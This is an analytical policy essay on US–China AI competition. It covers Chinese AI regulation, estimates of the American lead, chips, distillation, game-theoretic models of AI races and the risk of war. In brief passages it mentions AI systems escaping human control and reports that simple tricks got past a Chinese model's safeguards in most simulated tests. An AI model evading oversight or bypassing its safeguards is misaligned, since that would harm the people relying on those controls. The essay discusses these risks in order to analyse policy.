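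The Chinese government began regulating AI in 2021 with rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online. Rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), companies had to register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Platforms also added settings that let users switch recommendations off. Other demands, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce.

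After ChatGPT's release, China's regulator drafted much stricter rules for generative AI. The April 2023 draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and of everything their models produced, which is effectively impossible. Chinese scholars proposed specific changes, and Baidu and other large companies quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final version, issued in July, included many of these changes. Technical standards later gave developers a clearer, though still burdensome, way to comply.

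Chinese developers must register a public model with the government and test it extensively before release. Sheehan explains that the tests include thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and that a model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". Developers must screen their training data similarly. Some companies waited several months for approval. Others gave up on generative AI after seeing the requirements and turned to industrial uses of AI.

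China's best models were far behind the American ones when these rules took effect. The gap then shrank, although it had seemed likely to grow. By early 2025, DeepSeek's models had shaken confidence in Silicon Valley and caused American technology shares to lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value. China kept adding rules, including mandatory labels on AI-generated content from September 2025 and later measures on psychological harm and job losses.

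Sheehan concludes that AI regulation and competition are compatible. China largely caught up with the United States during four years in which it had the world's most burdensome AI rules, which he considers far heavier than anything in either version of Trump's testing order. He attributes the catch-up mainly to capital, researchers and computing power. He doesn't think the rules caused it, and he thinks the effect of policy "pales" beside those other factors. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies like Alibaba have the engineers to build large systems. He thinks America has regained some of its advantage since mid-2025 because its companies have much more money and compute.

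Sheehan's other explanation is the way China regulated, which officials call "small, fast, flexible". They wrote narrow rules for particular problems, reused tools from earlier rules, and often left the details to technical standards that companies helped to write. Regulators understood little about algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, but they learned a good deal from years of reviewing test results, and Sheehan says enforcement became more streamlined and reasonable.

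The number of generative AI services filed with China's regulator rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment paper treats as a sign of faster approval. But the rules took effect in mid-August 2023, so the first count covers only four and a half months, and the monthly rate rose by roughly 40%. Some of that increase may also reflect more companies applying.

China's experience is strong evidence that a country with heavy pre-release checks can compete in AI, but much weaker evidence that the checks did no harm. Nobody can observe how China would have done without the rules. It might have caught up several months sooner if companies hadn't waited for approval, and the companies that abandoned generative AI might have built something good.

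The same history can even be used to support the gift objection. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Beijing tightened its control over technology companies between 2020 and 2022, when it thought China had largely caught up in AI. ChatGPT then showed that China was behind, and officials softened their rules to help companies compete. Chinese policymakers evidently believed that strict rules would slow developers down, and China caught up after they softened them. But the crackdown isn't needed to explain why China was behind in 2022, since OpenAI had also overtaken Google, which had faced no such crackdown.

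The rules' different aims also limit the comparison. A Chinese developer can pass most of the test by teaching its model to avoid politics, which need not make the model worse at mathematics or programming. An American test for help with biological weapons, or for the ability to escape human control, might require fixes that nobody yet knows how to make. China's generative AI rules also apply to services for the public, so a company could keep training larger models while it waited for permission to release one. China's record therefore offers some reassurance about a 90-day test before release, but very little about a limit on the pace of research.

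## How large is the American lead, and what changes it?

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American models on public sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting the days since a public closed model first matched or beat the Chinese model's score on an index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader by December, scored 368.

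The size of the American lead depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lead was 64 days. It grew by 29 days over the next month, although nothing about Chinese research had changed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and if the model's release is dated to that day, the lead was 52 days. A developer that releases a model every three months, and is two months behind on each release day, will look five months behind just before its next release.

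Comparing open-weight models can also mislead about the gap between the two countries. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so China led America by about three months in that category. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Chinese companies have started to keep their best models private. If so, open-weight comparisons would overstate how far behind China is.

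### Why the estimates differ

Other measurements from 2026 range from four to eight months. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports an average open-weight lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

Some of the difference comes from the choice of test. CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of which had questions that developers could not have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. If a test's questions appear in a model's training data, its score will overstate its ability. American developers can benefit from this too, but the post's results suggest that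 public tests inflate the scores of open-weight models more.

Many benchmarks are also poor tests. When Epoch AI reviewed eight in October, it verified one, graded three as flawed and could not reach a verdict on the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Chinese models do worse in cybersecurity than in general ability. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the gap depended on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, the earlier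 GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The long attack requires a model to keep to a plan as well as to know the techniques. AISI considers the long-attack comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests.

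The gap was roughly the same in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese model released in October performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June.

All these figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its general index, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 five months earlier. If Kimi's true score was at the bottom of the range, it was more than eight months behind, because OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed that level the previous August. If its true score was at the top, it beat GPT-5.4 Pro, then one of the best American models. The difference between an estimate of four months and one of six may therefore not be meaningful.

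A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability when progress speeds up. In early 2026 the four-month lag equaled 8 points on Epoch AI's index, the same as the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months. Later that year Anthropic gained 8 points in about ten weeks, from 166 with Fable 5.1 to 174 with Fable 5.2, a score that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called a record. A three-month lag in December could therefore mean a larger difference in ability than a four-month lag did in spring. Someone who has to patch software before attackers get a similar model needs to know how many months they have, but in a contest between armies or companies the difference in ability matters more.

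### Models that are not on sale

These comparisons cover only released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American developer finishes a model two months before releasing it, and a Chinese developer releases its model immediately, a measured lead of three months is really five. Chinese companies also hold models back, partly because their government requires tests before release, so nobody outside the companies knows how large the correction should be.

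In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete cyberattacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and campaigns for controls on Chinese companies. But their rough estimate of five months fits AISI's range, so counting the restricted Mythos Preview does not reveal a much longer American lead in cybersecurity.

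### The argument of 2023

In 2023, some supporters of regulation thought that China was too far behind for American rules to matter. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, called fears of a Chinese advantage "overblown". It argued that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and depended on American research, and that Chinese developers already faced tighter restrictions. It concluded that even if rules slowed American companies, China was not poised to surge ahead.

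The lag has since become a much weaker reason for confidence. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compared models on sets of benchmarks suited to each period, giving the best result on each benchmark a score of 100. Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, averaged 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, China's DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials still took comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead until Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. The headline exaggerates, since Raschka estimates that K3 was 95 days behind at release. But with a lead that short, American delays are no longer harmless.

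The essay's point that China depends on American research has held up better. China can be close behind the United States and still depend on its research.

### Chips

America's largest advantage is in compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of nine to one, and Scott Alexander used ten to one. Counting compute by location understates how much China can use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Export law permits this because it covers the sale of chips, not remote access to them.

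Chip sales and smuggling could change America's lead in compute by far more than any AI safety law in force. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, America would add about 10 times as much, and if Washington also allowed sales of advanced chips to China, about twice as much. In one scenario with very large exports, China would add more than America.

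The table converts these ratios into time, assuming, as before, that each doubling of the compute advantage adds the same amount to the lead. The two right-hand columns show the lead if a tenfold advantage gives a lead of six months and if it gives a lead of one year, which is the low end of Alexander's estimate.

| Scenario for 2026 | American additions compared with Chinese | Lead if tenfold is worth six months | Lead if tenfold is worth a year |
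|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 times | 9 months | 18 months |
| Smuggling continues | 10 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| Advanced chips on sale to China | 2 times | 2 months | 4 months |

On the more cautious assumption, selling the chips would shorten the lead by about four months, while a 2% rise in training costs would shorten it by a day and a half. The table counts only the chips each country adds in one year and omits those it already had, but this error shrinks quickly. New AI capacity doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and at that rate the chips installed in the past year make up about 60% of the total. China's old stockpile therefore matters less each year, and a change in export policy can shift the balance within a year or two.

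Washington has since approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200, but China declined to buy it. According to the legal and security site Lawfare, Beijing wanted to steer demand toward Chinese chips. The approval has therefore probably reduced the American advantage much less than the twofold projection suggested. But Beijing could change its mind, and the United States would then depend on the limits in its own export rules to protect its advantage.

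Smuggling continues. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic.

Chinese factories are unlikely to replace these chips soon. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei would produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer and that those chips perform worse. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and SMIC would need many years to develop its own.

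Chinese models are only months behind American ones, which is strange if a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one or two years. One explanation is that a country's total compute matters less than whether a developer has enough chips in one place. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argued that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs when those used about 100,000 chips, and might keep up at several hundred thousand. It projected that a single frontier model would need millions by 2030, which would make it much harder for China to gather enough in one place. American compute is also spread over more companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.

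China most lacks compute for work other than the largest training runs. RAND lists serving customers, trying many research approaches and supporting a range of companies. Moonshot, for example, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it could not serve them all, Scientific American reported. A Chinese model can match an American one on a benchmark while far fewer people or AI agents are able to use it.

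The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expected the gap in AI ability to widen as chip controls took hold. China's lag in months has not clearly grown since then, and in cybersecurity it shrank. But AI progress has sped up, so the difference in ability may have widened anyway.

### Distillation and theft

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, lets Chinese developers make up for some of the compute they lack. According to Anthropic, they collect answers from American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts and also use the models as assistants in their own research. Both practices make chip controls less effective, although Anthropic thinks a developer still needs a minimum amount of compute to distil well.

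Nobody has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves Chinese companies, and the best-known evidence is ambiguous. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects K3's weak results in hacking tests with an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the American science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model. A distilled model learns mainly what its teacher's answers cover, and American companies restrict answers about hacking, so a model that writes excellent web pages but poor attacks fits the accusation. But K3's cyber score was uncertain because CAISI based it on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Three months later K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American model from June, so if distillation had weakened Moonshot's models, the company fixed the problem quickly.

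Stealing a model's weights would help Chinese developers far more, and Parrack cites RAND's finding that American developers were not on track to protect themselves against a determined state. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* quotes former FBI director Christopher Wray as saying that China's hacking programme was larger than those of all other major countries combined. That shows China has the means to steal a frontier model, but not that anyone there has done so.

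### Talent, energy and money

Chinese developers do not seem to lack skilled people. Even Anthropic, which wants to keep them behind, calls their talent world-class, and this fits what Sheehan found about top AI researchers. An American lead that depended on better researchers would therefore be fragile.

China has the advantage in energy. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* describes energy as China's "expanding edge" and hardware as the clearest American advantage. Cheap electricity helps only developers that have chips to run, so for now China's advantage is partly wasted. It would become more valuable if China bought or made many more chips while American companies were still waiting for data-centre power.

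The financial gap is very large. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. That is less than half a percent of Alexander's low estimate of $25 billion for training GPT-6. But Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, so it can raise much more than it earns. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term contest between open and closed models as more a question of economics than ability. It also predicts that closed developers will pull ahead where they can train directly on user feedback, which a company gets less of when its customers run the model on their own machines.

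American developers can also lose time through their own accidents. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A rule could save more of the lead than it uses up, but only if it actually prevents such a setback.

### Would an American slowdown slow China?

The analysis described in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls. If the boat slows down, so does the skier. As support, the article cites distillation, which Matt Sheehan believes Chinese developers rely on because they have about a tenth of America's compute.

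Chinese developers have learned from American developers' published methods and successful products. They can also use American open-weight models, although these help less now that the best Chinese open-weight model is ahead of Amazon's. Distillation and the use of American models as research assistants have probably become more important ways to learn as American companies publish less.

After an American slowdown began, Chinese developers would gain ground for a while because they could still learn from existing American models. The comparison with a water skier leaves out this initial gain. When the boat slows, the skier glides toward it before the rope goes slack and the skier loses speed.

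In a simple model, American developers progress at speed *g*. Chinese developers could progress at speed *s* without any American help, and they also close a fraction *k* of the remaining gap each month by learning from American models. The gap then settles at (*g* − *s*) / *k*. Let *g* be 1, meaning one month of progress at today's American pace per calendar month. Parrack guesses that the leading American developer's extra compute makes its research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival's at equal ability, so *s* is roughly one half. A three-month lead then implies that *k* is one sixth.

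If America slowed by a quarter in this model, China would eventually slow by a quarter too, but the American lead would shrink from 3 months of progress to 1.5. If America slowed by half, the lead would disappear. With any greater slowdown, China would take the lead because its own research would be faster than American research. If America paused completely, China would catch up in about four months. It would take three months if China kept up its present speed, so the slowdown that an American pause causes in China would delay it by only about a month.

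The result depends heavily on *s*, which nobody has measured. If Chinese developers could move at only a fifth of the American pace on their own, they would need six months to catch up with a paused America, and the September analysis would be much closer to the truth. It would be further from the truth if they already made most of their own discoveries. In October, Willison found only one American model ahead of K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' main index, which makes it harder to assume that Chinese developers can do little alone.

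Measures against distillation would lower *k*. Halving *k* would double the modeled lead to six months. Anthropic says that blocking distillation and closing the gaps in chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If *s* stayed at one half, even a 12-month lead would require *k* to fall by three quarters, which would be hard to achieve with rules against fraudulent accounts. Tighter chip controls would also help, by lowering *s*.

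Selling chips to China would shrink the American lead. If sales cut the leading American developer's compute advantage from 3.5 times to about 1.8, Chinese research could run at roughly three quarters of the American pace on its own. The lead would fall to 1.5 months even if American research didn't slow down, and China would move ahead if American research slowed by more than a quarter. American companies could then copy Chinese discoveries, which would be easy as long as Chinese developers kept publishing their weights.

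## When should China's behaviour decide American policy?

The United States leads by only about three months, so it could lose first place during a long pause that China didn't join. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argues in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026) that a rule whose domestic benefits exceed its domestic costs is worth having whatever China does. He therefore disagrees with the many people who conclude from this risk that America shouldn't regulate AI at all until China does.

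Sunstein starts with air pollution. Nobody would tell Americans to do without the Clean Air Act until China cleaned up its power plants, because reducing American pollution helps Americans even if nothing changes in China. The same reasoning covers much of AI law. Developers can already face lawsuits for libel, trespass and fraud, and it would be odd to suspend those laws until Beijing had similar ones. Sunstein would let a new federal commission build on them, for example to protect property and computer security.

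Climate change is a closer comparison, because greenhouse gases from any country warm the whole planet. Sunstein thinks American cuts are probably worthwhile even without Chinese ones, because they remove pollutants that make Americans ill, reduce the climate damage America suffers, and may encourage other countries to act. He concedes that he would need to say a lot more to justify the last claim.

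Both comparisons fail for a rule that would lose America its strategic position. A cleaner power plant doesn't help China overtake the United States, but a long delay to frontier models might. Chinese developers can also undo the benefits of an American AI rule. Every ton of carbon that America doesn't emit reduces warming slightly, however much China emits. But an AI disaster might be a single event, and stopping an American developer from causing it achieves little if a Chinese developer causes it a few months later. In a comment on Sunstein's essay, a reader named Matt Reardon accepted that some AI rules are worthwhile regardless of competition. He thought the real argument was about rules strong enough to protect against existential risks, because such rules directly affect who wins.

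Sunstein partly anticipates this. He wants the commission only if it would not stifle desirable innovation or endanger American interests, and he warns against a cybersecurity rule that would also limit AI's ability to stop cyberattacks. If strategic losses count as domestic costs, his principle is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how large those losses are. It settles the question for a law against AI fraud, but not for licensing or a pause.

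### Weighing a disaster against a Chinese lead

For those rules, lawmakers have to compare two dangers. A rule is worthwhile if

*f* × *D* > *r* × *H* + *K*

Here *f* is the fall in the chance of an AI disaster and *D* is the harm of that disaster. The rule's drawbacks are *rH* + *K*, where *r* is the rise in the chance of a Chinese lead, *H* is the harm of that lead, and *K* is the direct costs, such as compliance work and delayed products. If a Chinese leader in AI would be more careless than an American one, *f* has to be smaller.

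Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese lead would do 100 units of harm and a disaster 500. A testing rule cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, raises the chance of a Chinese lead by two points and has direct costs equivalent to 0.5 units. The rule prevents 5 units of expected harm and adds 2.5, so it is worthwhile. It would break even if it raised the chance of a Chinese lead by 4.5 points. At two points, it would break even if a disaster were only 2.5 times as bad as a Chinese lead.

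A year-long pause has larger effects. Suppose an American pause cuts the chance of disaster by four points, raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 30 points, and has direct costs of 3 units. It then does 13 units more harm than good. If China paused too, the chance of disaster might fall by eight points and the chance of a Chinese lead might not rise, for a net benefit of 37 units. The table adds the testing rule, assuming that a matching Chinese rule would raise *f* to 1.5 points and reduce *r* to zero.

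| Net benefit to the United States | China carries on | China does the same |
|---|---|---|
| Testing rule | 2.5 | 7 |
| Year-long pause | −13 | 37 |

China's behaviour affects how much good the testing rule does, but America should adopt it either way. With these numbers, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance that China joins is above 26%.

People who think an AI disaster could kill everyone may judge *D* to be thousands of times larger than *H*. The right-hand side of the formula then hardly matters to them, and they mainly need to know whether *f* is above zero. The answer still depends on China, because a pause that put a more careless developer ahead could make *f* negative.

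### Four games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest model of AI competition, the United States and China each either restrain their most powerful AI projects or race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, scores the outcomes. If both countries hold back, each gets 0. Winning the race safely is worth 1, losing it is worth −1, and an AI disaster is worth −9 to both. In this model, a country that races alone always wins, and two racing countries are equally likely to win.

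The post uses the same probability of disaster whether one country races or both do. Using separate probabilities produces four different games. In each table, the first number is the average American score and the second is the average Chinese score.

**Prisoner's dilemma.** The chance of disaster is 5% if one country races and 10% if both do.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
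| **US races** | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.9, −0.9 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of −0.9, although both would prefer 0. This game fits the belief that AI is only moderately dangerous and that a second racer adds little to the danger.

**Assurance game.** The chance of disaster is 15% if one country races and 20% if both do.

| | China restrains | China races |
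|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0, 0 | −2.2, −0.5 |
| **US races** | −0.5, −2.2 | −1.8, −1.8 |

America should now restrain itself if China does and race if China races. Winning is no longer attractive enough to justify starting a race, but once China has started one, most of the danger already exists. This game, also known as a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, describes the situation as seen by people who think that any project to build very powerful AI could easily go wrong and that one uncontrolled system would be enough for a disaster.

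**Chicken.** The chance of disaster is 5% if one country races and 30% if both do.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| **US races** | 0.5, −1.4 | −2.7, −2.7 |

America does best to race if China holds back and to hold back if China races, because joining the race would be worse than losing it. This assumes that a single unhurried project would be fairly safe, while a close contest would lead both sides to cut corners or go to war.

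**Harmony.** The chance of disaster is 15% if one country races and 40% if both do.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0, 0 | −2.2, −0.5 |
| **US races** | −0.5, −2.2 | −3.6, −3.6 |

People who believe both that a lone AI project is very dangerous and that a second one adds a lot more danger conclude that restraint is best whatever China does.

A forecast of China's behaviour changes America's best choice only in the assurance game and in chicken, and in opposite directions. In the assurance game, America should hold back if it thinks China is more than 44% likely to do the same. In chicken, it should race only if it thinks China is more than 72% likely to hold back.

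JD Vance's question about whether China would pause if America did matters most in the assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, America would have no reason to pause even if China were sure to do the same. In chicken, America would have a reason to hold back if it were confident that China wouldn't pause. So people who oppose a rule because "China won't slow down" are making an assumption about how dangerous AI is, as well as about China.

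Different AI policies can also correspond to different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in such games, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt.

### How dangerous does AI have to be?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It scores each country's security as its own AI capability minus some fraction of its rival's. A country that pauses alone always loses on this measure. The dilemma arises because the measure leaves out the harm of an AI disaster.

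The LessWrong post responds to the writer Hunter Ash's claim that mutual restraint would work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". If a disaster is *m* times as bad as winning is good, a country whose rival is holding back does better to hold back too once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + *m*). That threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a country can't lose by holding back when its rival is holding back too.

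In the comments, a reader objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, for instance to a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing. That would move the threshold back towards 50%. The post also assumes nothing happens if neither country builds the AI, which leaves out the medicines and wealth that both would give up or delay.

In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They assume that one country will certainly build AGI, and that each country chooses a careful or an accelerated programme. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A careful country facing an accelerating one finishes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A*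 − *B*) is greater than *c*, and an assurance game if it is smaller. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, it is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 2 and an assurance game when *c* is above 2.

In this model, one accelerating country already creates all the danger and a second adds none, so the game can't be chicken or harmony. Once China accelerates, American caution makes nobody safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

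*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad a disaster would have to be for countries to pause, given a 15% chance that a winner who raced would cause one. If the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and small advantages usually decide the race, the paper's formulas imply that both countries race when a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, in which each should pause if the other does and race if the other races. Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build the AI they are racing for makes restraint more attractive, and in one of the paper's examples it lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

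They also find cases where the leader pauses because its advantage is so large that it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees no other chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among players of an experimental game. The rival's hostility matters too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calculates that a moderately adversarial laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

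Roussel and colleagues call their safe option a moratorium, but in their equations a country that pauses can still safely win the race. Their results therefore apply better to careful development than to a real halt. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities).

### Racing to the Precipice

The countries in these games make a yes-or-no choice, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), developers choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing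 a disaster.

If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. A disaster gives everyone 0. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, but when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The table applies their formulas to two teams with *μ* = 2, which means a team gains as much from dropping every precaution as from raising its capability by half the full range.

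| Hostility | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (*e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Hostility raises the chance of disaster because a team that hates losing will accept more danger to win. Information can raise it too. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so with these numbers it takes full precautions. When everyone knows everything, the leader needs only to stay out of the second team's reach, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of hostility, *e*. Learning that a rival is close behind therefore makes disaster more likely. At maximum hostility, a leader that is 0.2 ahead has a safety level of only 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. If it were 0.6 ahead, the chance would be 40%.

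More competitors also raise the chance of disaster in most cases. Under maximum hostility and full information, going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67%. That strengthens the case for a federal safety rule that binds every American developer, even if Chinese companies ignore it.

The model assumes that the highest score always wins and that losing is never worse than a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies it to states and adds luck. Countries then compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but take fewer precautions if they learn that they are close. If small leads nearly always decide the race, making every country's capabilities public is more dangerous than letting each country know only its own. Otherwise it is safer. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, in which Americans chose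 speed over caution partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got with its own bomb.

The United States and China are close in AI capability, so publishing exact measurements of the lead could encourage both to rush if they think a small lead is decisive. If Arbel and Tokson are right that followers can usually catch up, openness about the lead should reduce that danger.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give another reason for openness. They model two companies that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the most advanced AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer sustainable but pacing can be, with the leader stopping to let safety knowledge or its rival catch up. At intermediate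 levels, either pattern can hold, so each company's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in the assurance game.

Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if two companies race and by 10% if both pace themselves. Both are then better off pacing if racing carries a constant annual risk of disaster above about 10%. But hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Racing to the Precipice, teams can't respond to each other's choices, so information can only affect how much risk a team takes at the start. Fudenberg and Koh think their results about companies might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

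### The danger of war

A race could also end in war, which is one part of the "triple risk" Rendall and colleagues describe, along with being overtaken and losing control of the AI. Governments can't measure a rival's AI capabilities as easily as they can count its missiles, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. Either side might also fear that the other could soon use AI to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis.

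Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking the data centres of a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous. They think a government would be more likely to risk an attack if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that America should not race for superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage, because the race could start a war. If Beijing also expected superintelligence to be decisive, it would have good reason to attack the American project first. An AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower would also be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it. This is a good reply to people who think the first superintelligence will decide everything, but it has less force against those who want a lead for ordinary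 military or commercial reasons, since a smaller prize gives China less reason to start a war.

The decision rule should also include the risk of war, which can be a reason for or against regulation. Regulation that eases the AI race makes a Chinese attack less likely, but if it lets China pull ahead, Washington might be tempted to attack while it still could.

Some safety work avoids this problem. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so America should develop and share ways to keep AI under control even if China does nothing in return. Of the four games, this is harmony. The main exception is a safety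 method that also makes AI more useful, because sharing it could help Chinese developers compete.

### What verification adds

In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone achieve nothing. If inspectors proved that China was holding back, America would still score 0.5 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. Verification helps if each country agrees to hold back only as long as the other does, and if inspectors can catch cheating early enough for the other side to resume racing. The cheating country then scores −0.9 in a two-way race instead of 0.5 for racing alone. With the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma table, a 36% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating worse than restraint.

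The threat to resume racing also has to be believable, as it is in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the best reply to a racing rival. It isn't believable in a game of chicken, because a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay out of the race, and the rival knows this. In a harmony game, America doesn't need inspections to justify its own restraint, though it would still be safer if China held back.

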